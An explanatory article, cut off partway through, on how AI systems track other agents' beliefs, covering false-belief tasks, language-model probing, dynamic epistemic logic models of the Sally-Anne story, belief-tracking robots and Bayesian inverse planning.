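# Belief Tracking in AI Systems, Programmed and Learned

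## What it means for a machine to represent another agent's belief

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to agents, and to use them to predict what the agents will do. The term comes from research on chimpanzees, and psychologists soon applied it to children. Computer scientists have long tried to build some of this ability into programs, since a machine that works alongside people will make mistakes if it treats everyone as having the same information it has. More recently, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to pass theory-of-mind tests without being designed to. Researchers disagree about what these results mean, and much of the disagreement concerns the false-belief task, which asks what an agent will think or do when something has changed without the agent's knowledge.

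### The false-belief task

Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue cupboard, and Maxi goes out to the playground. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to the green cupboard. When Maxi comes home, where will he look for it?

Maxi will look for the chocolate in the blue cupboard. To predict this and also keep track of where the chocolate is, anyone following the story needs two records: one of the world and one of what Maxi last saw. When his mother moves the chocolate while he is away, only the record of the world changes. In general, every event in a story must update the record of the world, but it must update an agent's record only if the agent sees it or hears about it.

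In *Beliefs about Beliefs*, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983) tested children aged three to nine with two stories of this form. None of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, but 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds did. Forgetting explains little of this, because the 4–6-year-olds who went wrong had forgotten where the object was first in only about 20% of cases. Later in the stories, the main character wanted either to mislead a rival about the object's location or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had answered the first question correctly worked out, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one, not knowing that the object was there. They could use his false belief to make a further inference, which the first question did not require.

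Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that children move from below chance to above chance during the preschool years. Three-year-olds score below chance because, rather than guessing, they tend to say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is, as one would expect of a child who consults only the record of the world.

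### Why the belief has to be false

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" and applied it to any creature that attributes mental states to itself and others. They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as a banana hanging out of reach, and then offered it photographs, one of which showed the solution. The chimpanzee nearly always chose correctly. Several philosophers objected that this proved little, because the chimpanzee might have picked what it would do itself to get the banana, without thinking about what the person wanted (Open University, *Animal understanding of human goals and intentions*).

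Daniel Dennett was one of these philosophers, and Wimmer and Perner reused the title of his commentary, *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978), for their paper five years later. Bloom and German explain the reasoning in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (2000). Suppose that A knows the chocolate is in the basket and watches B hunting for food. A can predict that B will go to the basket without attributing any belief to B, because the chocolate is there. A prediction based on B's belief differs from one based on the facts only when the belief is false. As long as the belief is true, an observer can't tell which kind of prediction A is making, however many succeed.

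According to the podcast Neurodiving's episode *An Intellectualist Fossil*, the idea came to Dennett at a puppet show in 1964, and he thought researchers should look for spontaneous reactions, such as an audience's laughter, because answers to verbal questions would be impossible to interpret. Psychologists mostly ignored this warning, and the standard tests rely on verbal questions. In the version that Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) simplified for autistic children, a doll called Sally leaves something in her basket, another doll called Anne moves it to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look. Most tests of language models have the same form but present the story and the question only as text.

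### What the controls rule out

A system that keeps only one record can pass a false-belief test if it keeps the right record. For example, the rule "name the first place the story mentions" gives the correct answer for Maxi, "blue cupboard", without representing Maxi at all. Experimenters therefore ask other questions alongside the one about belief. Wellman and colleagues describe the usual two, which ask where the chocolate really is and where Maxi put it. These check that the child has followed the move and remembers the original place.

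The true-belief control is a matched story in which Maxi stays and watches the move, so the right answer becomes the green cupboard. When the score covers both versions, a rule that always picks the old place fails, and so does a rule that always picks the present place. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tests language models on a set of such stories that an earlier group had written and tried on people. The set has 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. The versions vary whether the character sees the move and whether the question mentions thinking or only an action. They also vary the order in which the story mentions the two places, so that always naming the last place mentioned does no better than chance. People answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly.

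A child can pass some of these controls with either of two simpler strategies. One is to reason that Maxi did not see the move, so he does not know about it and will look in the wrong place. With two cupboards there is only one wrong place, so the child answers correctly without working out what Maxi believes. Adding a third hiding place reveals this strategy, and children do not reliably pass that version until they are six or seven, according to Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021). The other strategy is a simple rule that seeing is knowing. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues report that children who use this rule also fail true-belief tasks, which is a good reason to score true-belief and false-belief tasks together.

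The other strategy is to keep an outdated record without attaching it to anybody. Bloom and German point to the "false photograph" task, in which a camera takes a picture of a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the picture shows. The task has the same structure as the Maxi story, with a photograph in place of a belief, and three-year-olds fail it too. Bloom and German take this to mean that a young child's failure on the Maxi story may have little to do with beliefs. A program's success may also have little to do with beliefs, because the program could store an old state of the world without linking it to Maxi rather than to his mother. Stories with several characters who saw different things test for this better than the original story does.

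A second-order belief is one agent's belief about another's belief, as in "Mary thinks John thinks the chocolate is in the drawer". *John thinks that Mary thinks that…* tested the understanding of such beliefs in children aged five to ten. Suppose Maxi looks through the kitchen window and sees the chocolate being moved from the blue cupboard to the green one, but his mother does not notice him. Maxi now correctly believes the chocolate is in the green cupboard, while his mother thinks he believes it is in the blue one. Anyone following the story needs separate records of what Maxi believes and what his mother thinks he believes. With three agents, the number of records grows from three at the first order to six at the second and twelve at the third, even without counting beliefs about one's own beliefs.

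### How a language model computes an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In post-training, they then train it further on instructions with good replies, on people's preferences between replies, or on rewards for correct answers. After that, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes its input, change from one text to the next. Each token starts as a list of numbers, which each layer of the network then revises.

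Most of the components that matter for belief tracking are attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula. A head computes a query *q* for the current word, and a key *k<sub>j</sub>* and a value *v<sub>j</sub>* for each word *j* it can draw on. It scores each word by *q·k<sub>j</sub>*/√*d*, where *d* is the length of the key, converts the scores into weights *a<sub>j</sub>* that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ *a<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*. Many heads work in parallel in each layer, and they can specialise. One might link a pronoun to a name, and another a verb to its object. In the usual chatbot design, a head can draw only on the current word and the words before it. So if a model is to complete "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in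 the…" with "blue", attention heads have to carry whatever it has extracted about the first cupboard, and about who was out of the room when, to the end of the sentence.

Researchers can also test a model without asking it to converse. Kouwenhoven and colleagues give the model the story and an unfinished sentence, compute how probable each of the two places is as the next word, and count the more probable one as the model's answer.

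### Three senses of "represents"

Suppose a model prefers "blue" here and "green" in the matched story where Maxi watches. Whether it represents Maxi's belief depends on how strictly we define "represent". Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence, each corresponding to a stricter definition than the last.

In the weakest, behavioural sense, a system represents another agent's belief if it answers questions as if it tracked that belief. Anyone can test this on any system without examining its internals, and compare the scores with those of people, as the psychologist Michal Kosinski did. But a system can also give the same answers because it remembers the test, which psychologists have described in print for forty years, or because it relies on regularities in the wording. Bloom and German argued that a child's failure on the false-belief task tells us little, but that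 success would be impressive even in a chimpanzee. A language model's success may also tell us little. Varying the stories narrows down the possible explanations but doesn't leave only one.

A stronger sense requires that the belief be decodable from the network's activations. Researchers record the activations and train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain that information. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn to do the task itself, in which case its success wouldn't show that the network represents the belief. They also caution that a network can contain information without using it.

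The causal sense addresses the second caution by requiring that the internal state encoding the belief produce the model's answer. Researchers can test this by changing the activations so that Maxi's encoded belief moves from blue to green. If the model then answers that he will look in the green cupboard, the encoding probably produces the answer. But an intervention that merely made the word "green" more likely would have the same effect. A change that altered the model's prediction about Maxi without altering its answer about the chocolate's real location would be more convincing.

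The clearest case that meets all three standards is Othello-GPT, a small network that tracks a game board rather than beliefs. Researchers trained it to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Probes recovered the full state of the board from its activations, and when the researchers edited that internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. In later work, simple probes succeeded only when they coded each square as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. A network's variables may not be the ones researchers expect, so a probe for "Maxi's belief" could miss a representation that divides the story up differently. For theory of mind in language models, van Duijn and colleagues rate the behavioural evidence as extensive and the evidence at the other two levels as sparse.

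### Format and origin

People who ask whether a machine "really" represents beliefs are often asking instead about the representation's format or origin. The format may be an explicit record, such as a table with a row for each agent that a programmer can read, or a pattern of activations across a network, which nobody can read without further work. A programmer may have written the representation by hand, or a network may have learned it, either from examples labeled with the agent's beliefs or while training for something else.

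Some researchers want to settle the matter by definition. In a chapter of Dan Sperber's collection *Metarepresentations* (2000), Dennett complained that "we still do not know what we (all) mean" by representation. He noted that many would count any internal state that is about a predator's prey and guides the predator to it, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks reserved the word for the data structures of classical AI. On Brooks's usage, a neural network could do well on all three tests above and still not represent Maxi's belief. This usage restricts the format of a representation but leaves open whether the network tracks the belief.

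| Origin | Explicit record | Pattern spread over a network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | A logic program that lists the situations each agent considers possible | |
| Trained on belief labels | | A memory network that learns from stories paired with the right answers to belief questions |
| Learned as a by-product | | OLMo 2, a language model that learns to predict text |

The hand-coded example might use dynamic epistemic logic, a formal system with rules for how events change what agents know and believe. Memory networks are an older kind of neural network that stores the sentences of a story and looks them up to answer questions. OLMo 2 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table classifies it only by how it would have acquired the ability to track beliefs. Evidence is needed to determine whether it tracks them in more than the behavioural sense.

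The filled cells lie mostly along a diagonal because what programmers write tends to be explicit and what networks learn tends to be diffuse, which is probably why people confuse the two distinctions. But one could train a network on labelled stories to fill in a readable table of beliefs. Some recent systems mix origins, with a programmer laying out the table and a language model filling it in. The right-hand column holds two systems with the same format but quite different histories. A probe might find Maxi's belief in both, but that wouldn't show whether anyone had taught it to them.

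Establishing where the ability came from requires a different kind of evidence, namely what the training data contained and when the ability appeared. Few developers publish enough to allow this. OLMo 2's did, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched its training data for their test stories and found none. The model therefore could not have memorized those particular stories, but it still learned from text about beliefs, since novels, news reports and gossip often describe what people wrongly thought. Calling the ability a "by-product" means that nobody made belief tracking the goal of training or supplied correct beliefs as labels.

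## Systems with belief rules written in logic

When a programmer writes a system's belief rules by hand, we know where its ability to track beliefs came from, and anyone can read how it represents them. It is harder to tell how much of the work the programmer did and how much the program does on its own. Dynamic epistemic logic is a good case for studying this because its rules are few and exact, and researchers have used it to solve false-belief tasks on paper, in software and on a robot.

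### Worlds, arrows and events

In this logic, a situation is a set of possible worlds. Each world specifies every fact under discussion, such as whether the marble is in the basket, and one of the worlds is the actual one. Each agent has arrows between worlds. If one of Sally's arrows runs from world *w* to world *v*, in *w* she considers *v* possible. She believes a statement in *w* if it is true in every world that her arrows reach from *w*. If they reach one world with the marble in the basket and another with the marble in the box, she has no belief about which of the two it is in.

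Beliefs about beliefs use the same arrows. To check whether Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, you follow Anne's arrows from the actual world, then Sally's arrows from each world you reach, and see whether the marble is in the basket in every world where you end up. A third-order belief takes three steps. One diagram therefore represents beliefs of every order, whereas separate records of who thinks what about whom multiply quickly.

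The arrows must meet different conditions depending on whether they stand for knowledge or belief. For knowledge, logicians usually require that every world have an arrow to itself (reflexivity), that every arrow be matched by one in the opposite direction (symmetry), and that two arrows in a row imply a direct one (transitivity). This combination is called S5. Reflexivity guarantees that whatever Sally knows is true, because the actual world is always among those she considers possible. For the same reason, it rules out false beliefs. The usual conditions for belief, KD45, drop reflexivity and symmetry. They keep transitivity and add two weaker conditions. Every world must have at least one arrow leading out of it (seriality), and if Sally's arrows from a world reach two others, arrows must also run between those two (the Euclidean condition). Seriality keeps her beliefs consistent. The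 other conditions mean that she is never wrong about what she believes.

In *Seeing is Believing* (2018), Bolander considers an agent who assumes that everyone else believes whatever she believes. If she believes that the marble is not in the basket, she must also believe that Sally believes this. She cannot then attribute the opposite belief to Sally, because Sally's beliefs would be contradictory, which seriality forbids. As long as she knows where the marble is, she gives the same wrong answer as most three-year-olds.

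Events get the same treatment as worlds. An event model is a set of possible events, each with a precondition, which has to hold for the event to happen, and an effect on the facts. Arrows between events show what each agent thinks may be happening. If Anne moves the marble while Sally thinks that nothing is going on, Sally has an arrow from "Anne moves the marble" to "nothing happens". An operation called the product update then combines the worlds with the events:

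1. Pair each world *w* with each event *e* whose precondition holds in *w*. Every pair (*w*, *e*) is a new world.
2. Give (*w*, *e*) the facts of *w*, except where the effect of *e* changes them.
3. Draw an agent's arrow from (*w*, *e*) to (*v*, *f*) if the agent had an arrow from *w* to *v* and also has one from *e* to *f*.

Sally considers a new situation possible if she considered the old situation possible and thinks the event that turns the old one into the new one may have happened.

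### Sally and Anne, step by step

After Sally has put her marble in the basket and left the room, there is a single world, *w*, in which the marble is in the basket. Sally and Anne each have an arrow from *w* to itself, so each believes that the marble is in the basket, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end.

Now Anne moves the marble to the box. The event model contains two events, *move* and *nothing*, and neither has a precondition. The effect of *move* is that the marble is in the box and no longer in the basket, while *nothing* has no effect. Anne knows what she is doing, so her arrow from *move* leads back to *move*. Sally's arrow from *move* leads to *nothing*. From *nothing*, both have an arrow back to *nothing*, since Sally has no idea that Anne might be up to something. The product update gives two worlds:

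| World | Marble | Sally's arrow leads to | Anne's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*w*, *move*), the actual world | box | (*w*, *nothing*) | (*w*, *move*) |
| (*w*, *nothing*) | basket | (*w*, *nothing*) | (*w*, *nothing*) |

Sally's arrow in the first row comes from combining her arrow from *w* to *w* with her arrow from *move* to *nothing*. She has no arrow from *move* to *move*, so none of her arrows leads back to the actual world. The marble is in the box, but in the only world Sally considers possible, it is in the basket. Her arrows meet all the KD45 conditions, but the diagram is not a valid S5 model because her arrows are not reflexive.

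The table also shows second-order beliefs. Following Anne's arrow and then Sally's leads to the world where the marble is in the basket, so Anne believes that Sally is mistaken. Following Sally's arrow and then Anne's leads to the same world, so Sally believes that Anne still thinks the marble is in the basket. When Sally comes back, the update records in both worlds that she is in the room but leaves the arrows unchanged, because she learns nothing about what is in the box by entering.

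### The rule about who sees what

Bolander works through this version and then points out a flaw. If Sally never leaves, Anne still performs the same action, so the same event model should apply. The product update then again leaves Sally believing that the marble is in the basket, although she watched it go into the box. This shortened story is a true-belief control, and the formalisation fails it. The error comes from Sally's arrow from *move* to *nothing*. Whoever drew that arrow already knew that Sally was out of the room, and so had done the difficult part of the task before the program started.

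He fixes this by making the arrows conditional. He adds facts of the form "Sally sees Anne", meaning that Sally observes whatever Anne does. Sally's arrow from *move* now leads to *move* if she sees Anne and to *nothing* if she doesn't. With this change, two general-purpose actions are enough for the whole story. In the first, an agent makes something true, everyone who sees the agent comes to believe it, and everyone else thinks that nothing happened. The second changes who sees whom. The story is then a starting world and four actions: Sally puts the marble in the basket, Sally and Anne stop seeing each other, Anne moves the marble, and they see each other again. If we leave out the second and fourth actions, Sally correctly believes that the marble is in the box.

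The conditional arrows also handle a second-order false belief. Suppose Sally leaves but then peeks through a window without Anne noticing. Just before Anne moves the marble, there are two worlds, both with the marble in the basket. Sally sees Anne in the actual world, *peek*, but not in the other, *no-peek*. Sally's arrow from *peek* leads back to *peek*, and Anne's leads to *no-peek*. Both agents' arrows from *no-peek* lead back to *no-peek*.

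Anne moves the marble, and the actual world becomes (*peek*, *move*), with the marble in the box. Sally saw the move, so her arrow leads back to the same world and she is right about the marble. Anne's arrow leads to (*no-peek*, *move*), where the marble is also in the box but Sally is not watching. From there, Sally's arrow leads to (*no-peek*, *nothing*), where the marble is in the basket. Anne therefore wrongly believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. Following Sally's arrow, then Anne's, then Sally's again also leads to a world where the marble is in the basket, so Sally knows what Anne thinks she thinks.

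Bolander uses the same calculation for a story about John, Mary and a bar of chocolate. He also proves that ordinary arrows, without conditions, can't produce this result from an action with only two events. The smallest ordinary event model that works has three events, already arranged in the same pattern as the final answer. With ordinary arrows, a programmer would therefore have to write "Mary falsely thinks that John isn't watching" into the description of Mary moving the chocolate. The conditional version keeps the description of the action the same in every story. It also uses only two events for an action that some of *n* agents may or may not see, while an ordinary event model needs 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> + 1.

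Even so, the programmer still supplies a good deal:

- the agents, the relevant facts and the starting world;
- the effect of each action on the facts;
- who sees whom at the start, and which actions change this;
- the rule that those who see an action believe its result and everyone else believes that nothing happened.

Somebody also has to translate each sentence of the story into one of the actions, although newer systems such as DEL-ToM pair the logic with a language model. The program then tracks the beliefs by itself, without error and to any depth, which most earlier hand-coded systems could not do. Of the six that Bolander reviews, four stopped at first- or second-order beliefs. A fifth had no such limit but needed to be told who observed what at each moment, and the sixth had no explicit representation of actions. If a neural network answers correctly on the same stories, including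 the true-belief versions, it must have learned something that does the job of the observation rule, since nobody programmed that rule into it.

The observation rule is also open to dispute. As Bolander notes, Sally might suspect Anne if she knew that Anne wanted the marble, but the task as psychologists use it sets such suspicions aside. A more serious problem arises if Anne truthfully announces to Sally that the marble is in the box. The standard update deletes every world in which the announcement is false, including the only one that Sally considered possible. This leaves her with no arrows, and an agent with no arrows believes everything, including contradictions. So this version of the logic can describe how Sally comes to have a false belief but not how she corrects it. For that, and for the many false-belief tasks in which a character lies, Bolander recommends plausibility models,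 in which agents rank the worlds and can fall back on one they had thought unlikely.

People also miss things that happen in front of them. In a well-known experiment, viewers count basketball passes in a video while someone in a gorilla suit walks through the players, and about half of the viewers don't notice. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (Belardinelli and Bolander, 2023) extends the logic to cases like this. In an earlier model, each agent attended either to everything or to nothing. The new model represents attention separately for each agent and each fact, so a viewer can follow the passes and miss the gorilla. The viewer can also be wrong about what she is attending to and believe that she would have noticed a gorilla.

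Under the principle of inertia, which Bolander's rule for absent agents also follows, such a viewer keeps whatever beliefs she had before. If she had no opinion about gorillas, she still has none afterwards. Actual viewers tend to conclude that there was no gorilla, and are surprised to learn otherwise. Belardinelli and Bolander therefore let the modeller give each agent a default value for facts she doesn't attend to, such as "no gorilla". This fits people better, but the modeller has to know and write down one more fact about human psychology.

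### What the reasoning costs

Sally's story needs only two or three worlds, but longer stories can need far more. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) studied the general problem of deciding whether a statement about somebody's beliefs is true after a given sequence of actions, starting from a given situation. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input. No known method solves every case of the problem in polynomial time.

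The proof turns logical puzzles of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that…" into questions about belief. "For every" becomes "agent 1 believes that", which concerns all the worlds the agent considers possible, and "there is" becomes "agent 2 considers it possible that". These puzzles are known to be PSPACE-complete, so the questions about belief must be at least as hard. The result holds under both the S5 and KD45 conditions, so the difficulty does not depend on allowing false beliefs.

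Van de Pol and colleagues varied seven quantities, including the number of agents, the number of facts, the number of actions and the order of the belief in question. They found that the problem is manageable if one pair of these quantities is small, the number of actions (*u*) and the largest number of events in any action (*e*). The running time is at most *e<sup>u</sup>* times a polynomial in the length of the input. Each action can multiply the number of worlds by *e*, because the product update pairs every world with every event. With two events per action, ten actions can multiply the number of worlds by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. Limiting the number of agents and the order of belief does not help if the sequence of actions can be long.

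The problem is intractable even for first-order beliefs, and it is tractable at any order when *e* and *u* are small, so the order of the beliefs is not the source of the intractability. People do find higher-order beliefs hard, but Van de Pol and colleagues suggest that this may be for other reasons, such as limited working memory.

These are worst cases, and false-belief stories are much easier. Bolander's formalisations never use more than four events per action, and many of the pairs that the product update creates can be discarded because no chain of arrows leads to them from the actual world. Van de Pol and colleagues leave open the empirical question of whether everyday social situations are also this small.

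One way to reduce the computation is to describe the worlds with a formula instead of listing them, as Gattinger (2019) does in *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL*. For the end of Sally's story, the formula amounts to "Sally is in the room, and the marble is in the basket if and only if the move did not happen". Both worlds satisfy it, and a second formula restricts Sally's belief to the world in which the move did not happen. A computer can then check her belief by manipulating formulas, which Gattinger expects to be faster in practice, though not in the worst case. He encodes the simpler version of the story, in which the modeller decides in advance that Sally misses the move.

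The logic also idealises people, since an agent in these models believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, however remote. *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* therefore questions whether epistemic logic can model the higher-order reasoning of real agents, and proposes a framework closer to the findings of cognitive science. The objection matters more for a robot that has to predict what a colleague has worked out than for the marble example, which involves hardly any deduction.

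### Robots that track what people believe

A robot has the further problem that nobody tells it the story, so it has to work out from its cameras who did what and who was looking. Scassellati's *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, an early design from MIT, set out how to base a robot on two theories of child development, by the psychologists Alan Leslie and Simon Baron-Cohen. Scassellati built perceptual components that picked out objects of interest, partly by what other people were attending to, and tracked them. He aimed for the robot to detect eye contact, distinguish things that move by themselves and attribute intentions to them. The design also aimed to track false beliefs, but these components did not yet do so.

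Some robots have tracked people's beliefs by keeping a separate database for each person. *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes two. Cynthia Breazeal's robot updated each person's database only with what it inferred that person could see. Rachid Alami's group in Toulouse used a similar method, in which the robot computed each person's visual perspective from a detailed three-dimensional model of the scene. Both robots passed a first-order Sally-Anne task. However, both relied on the assumption that people believe what they last saw, and neither nested one person's database inside another's, so neither could represent what Anne thinks Sally thinks.

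Dissing and Bolander implemented Bolander's logic on Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Two people stood at a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes. They could move the cubes and leave or enter the room. Two cameras on tripods beside the robot tracked their faces, bodies and hands. Printed markers on the cubes and boxes made them easy to recognise. The software turned what it detected into actions such as "A puts the red cube in box 1", and each action updated a diagram of worlds and arrows like the one for Sally.

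The robot correctly identified the false belief in all 25 trials, which involved 50 people unfamiliar with it. In most trials, however, someone had to repeat an action that the robot had missed, usually because a cube moved too fast for the camera. The perfect score therefore shows that the reasoning works when the robot perceives the right events, but not how often the robot would be right if people behaved normally and nobody stepped in.

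The researchers also designed a second-order task on paper and acted it out in front of the robot, without programming anything for it. The red cube starts in box 1, and A leaves the room. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves as well. C puts it back in box 1. Then A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. A and B now both believe, correctly, that the cube is in box 2, but each thinks the other believes it is in box 1. The robot answered correctly when asked what A believes and what A thinks B believes. Dissing and Bolander know of no earlier robot that had passed a higher-order task.

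The robot also uses the beliefs it tracks to decide when to speak. When a person says she has come for a certain cube, or reaches for a box, the robot tells her where the cube is only if the cube has moved without her knowledge. Otherwise it keeps quiet, since people find it annoying to hear what they already know.

This depends on several assumptions. The robot assumes that all its beliefs are correct, so it can't discover that it is wrong about the scene. It also assumes that everyone in the room sees everything that happens there, and that everyone concerned notices when someone enters or leaves. The robot therefore can't handle someone peeking through a window, although the logic can. Neither the robot nor the logic can model people telling each other things.

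In *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue that symbolic systems like Dissing and Bolander's are brittle when the input is noisy. The repeated actions in Dissing and Bolander's trials support this. Yuan and Liu's team built a system that combines video from several cameras to find the most probable account of where every person and object is. It weighs evidence such as whether an object looks the same from different angles, whether it would have had to move impossibly fast, and who was holding it. The scenes were difficult because three people moved 12 to 16 similar cups around, sometimes between rooms.

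The system correctly answered 81% of 200 questions about where a person thought a cup was, compared with 39% for a baseline that named some object of the same kind. In simpler scenes with one camera and a wider range of objects, the system answered 94% of 100 questions correctly and did about equally well on true and false beliefs, so it wasn't just favouring the old or present location.

This system assigns probabilities to what happened in the room. It then works out a person's beliefs using a fixed rule, much like the one in earlier robots, that people believe things are where they last saw them. The probabilities make it better at handling noise than a purely symbolic system, but its theory of belief is just as hand-coded and covers only first-order beliefs. Unlike inverse planning, it does not infer beliefs from what a person chooses to do.

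All of these robots work out someone's beliefs after the events that produced them. A robot that plans ahead can also predict that a partner will soon have a false belief, and act on that prediction. This is generally harder than updating a diagram, because the robot has to compare many possible futures. In full dynamic epistemic logic, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists. Alami's group works with a restricted version in which one robot and one person share a task. Their 2023 planner predicted first-order false beliefs and had the robot correct the relevant ones as soon as the two met again.

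Its successor, described in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024), also models what the person expects the robot to have done. In their example, a person and a robot must sort cubes from two tables into two opaque boxes, keeping each table's cubes in a separate box. While the person fetches a white cube from the other table, the robot puts a red one in box 1. As far as the person knows, the red cube could still be on the table, in the robot's hand, or in either box. On returning, the person can see that it is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, so it must be in one of the boxes. The robot can then say that box 2 is empty, or wait for the person to ask. If there is also a yellow cube from the same table as the red one, the robot can hold it until the person returns and then put it in box 1 in plain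 view. Since cubes from the same table share a box, the person can infer that the red cube is in box 1 too.

This planner uses a different observation rule from Bolander's formalisation, in which an absent agent is certain that nothing happened. Here the absent person considers every action the robot might have taken, including none, and so ends up uncertain rather than mistaken. This is more realistic for a partner who knows that the robot is busy with a shared task, but it works only if the planner knows what the person expects of the robot. Shekhar and colleagues assume that the person correctly understands the robot's abilities and its part of the task, and can be wrong only about the facts. They also limit how many actions the robot may take while the person is away.

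That limit largely determines how much computation planning takes, since every extra unseen action multiplies the possibilities the person has to consider. With three cubes and transparent boxes, raising the limit from two actions to four doubled the largest number of worlds in any state from 7 to 14 and increased the planning time from about ten minutes to nearly three hours. The group tested the planner on this task and a cooking task, both in simulation, and had not yet tried it with people.

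## Systems that infer beliefs by probability

The robots described so far work out what a person believes from what she could see. Often an observer doesn't know what the person saw and must infer her beliefs from her behaviour. If Maxi comes home and walks straight to the blue cupboard, he probably thinks the chocolate is there. We can conclude this without knowing where he was when his mother moved it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared this kind of inference to vision. A graphics program computes an image from a description of a scene, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Similarly, a planner computes actions from beliefs and goals, and an observer can run the planner in reverse to infer the beliefs and goals from the actions.

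Inferring a person's beliefs and goals from their actions is harder than predicting their actions from their beliefs and goals, because many combinations of belief and goal lead to the same action. A woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back may have changed her mind, finished an errand or be behaving erratically. Inverse planning assigns a probability to each explanation.

### From action back to belief

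The planner usually works on a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent who has to act without seeing everything. It specifies:

- the states the world can be in and the actions available to the agent;
- how likely each action is to lead from one state to another;
- the reward or cost of each action in each state;
- what the agent is likely to observe in each state.

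The agent may see only part of the state, so it keeps a belief, which here means a probability for every state the world might be in. It updates these probabilities after each observation and chooses actions that it expects to serve its goal well. Sally can be 90% sure that the marble is in the basket, whereas in dynamic epistemic logic she either considers a world possible or doesn't.

To reverse the planner, an observer applies Bayes' rule:

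P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every combination of belief and goal, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to one.

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, comes from the planner, which works out what an agent with each combination of belief and goal would do. To allow for imperfect choices, modellers usually make the probability of an action proportional to *e*<sup>*βU*</sup>, where *U* is the benefit the agent expects from the action minus the action's cost. The agent acts at random when *β* is zero and almost always picks the best action when *β* is large.

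The second factor, the prior, is how probable the observer thought the combination was before seeing the action. A modeller can give every combination the same prior or base the prior on what the agent could see. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) takes the second approach. It adds one factor for what the agent sees from where it stands and another for how that changes its earlier belief. These two factors serve the same purpose as the observation rule in the logic-based systems, so the method can infer beliefs forwards from what an agent saw and backwards from what it did.

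Suppose an agent wants an apple, and there are two closed boxes, A and B. The agent opens A with probability 0.9 if it believes the apple is there and 0.1 if it doesn't. Before the agent acts, an observer assigns a probability of 0.3 to the agent believing the apple is in A. Then the agent opens A. The probability that the agent has the belief and opens A is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that it lacks the belief and opens A is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The new probability of the belief is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The calculation doesn't use the apple's actual location, so an observer who knows the apple is in B should conclude that the agent probably has a false belief.

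If the observer doesn't know the agent's goal either, she has to infer the belief and the goal together. Suppose the agent is equally likely to want the apple or a key, and everyone knows the key is in B. An agent who wants the key opens A only by mistake, with probability 0.1.

| Agent believes apple is in A? | Agent wants | Prior | Likelihood of opening A | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
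| yes | apple | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.61 |
| yes | key | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.07 |
| no | apple | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.16 |
| no | key | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.16 |

Summed over the rows, the probability that the agent believes the apple is in A rises from 0.30 to 0.68, and the probability that it wants the apple rises from 0.50 to 0.77. The observer has learned something about both from one action, though less about the belief than when she knew the goal.

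### The food-truck experiments

The 2009 version of inverse planning inferred only goals. It assumed that agents see everything, so their beliefs always matched the world. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), also by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, modeled beliefs and desires together. The 2017 paper tested a model of this kind on a large set of scenes.

In a typical scene, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had falsely believed that the Mexican truck, which was not in the scene, was parked behind the building.

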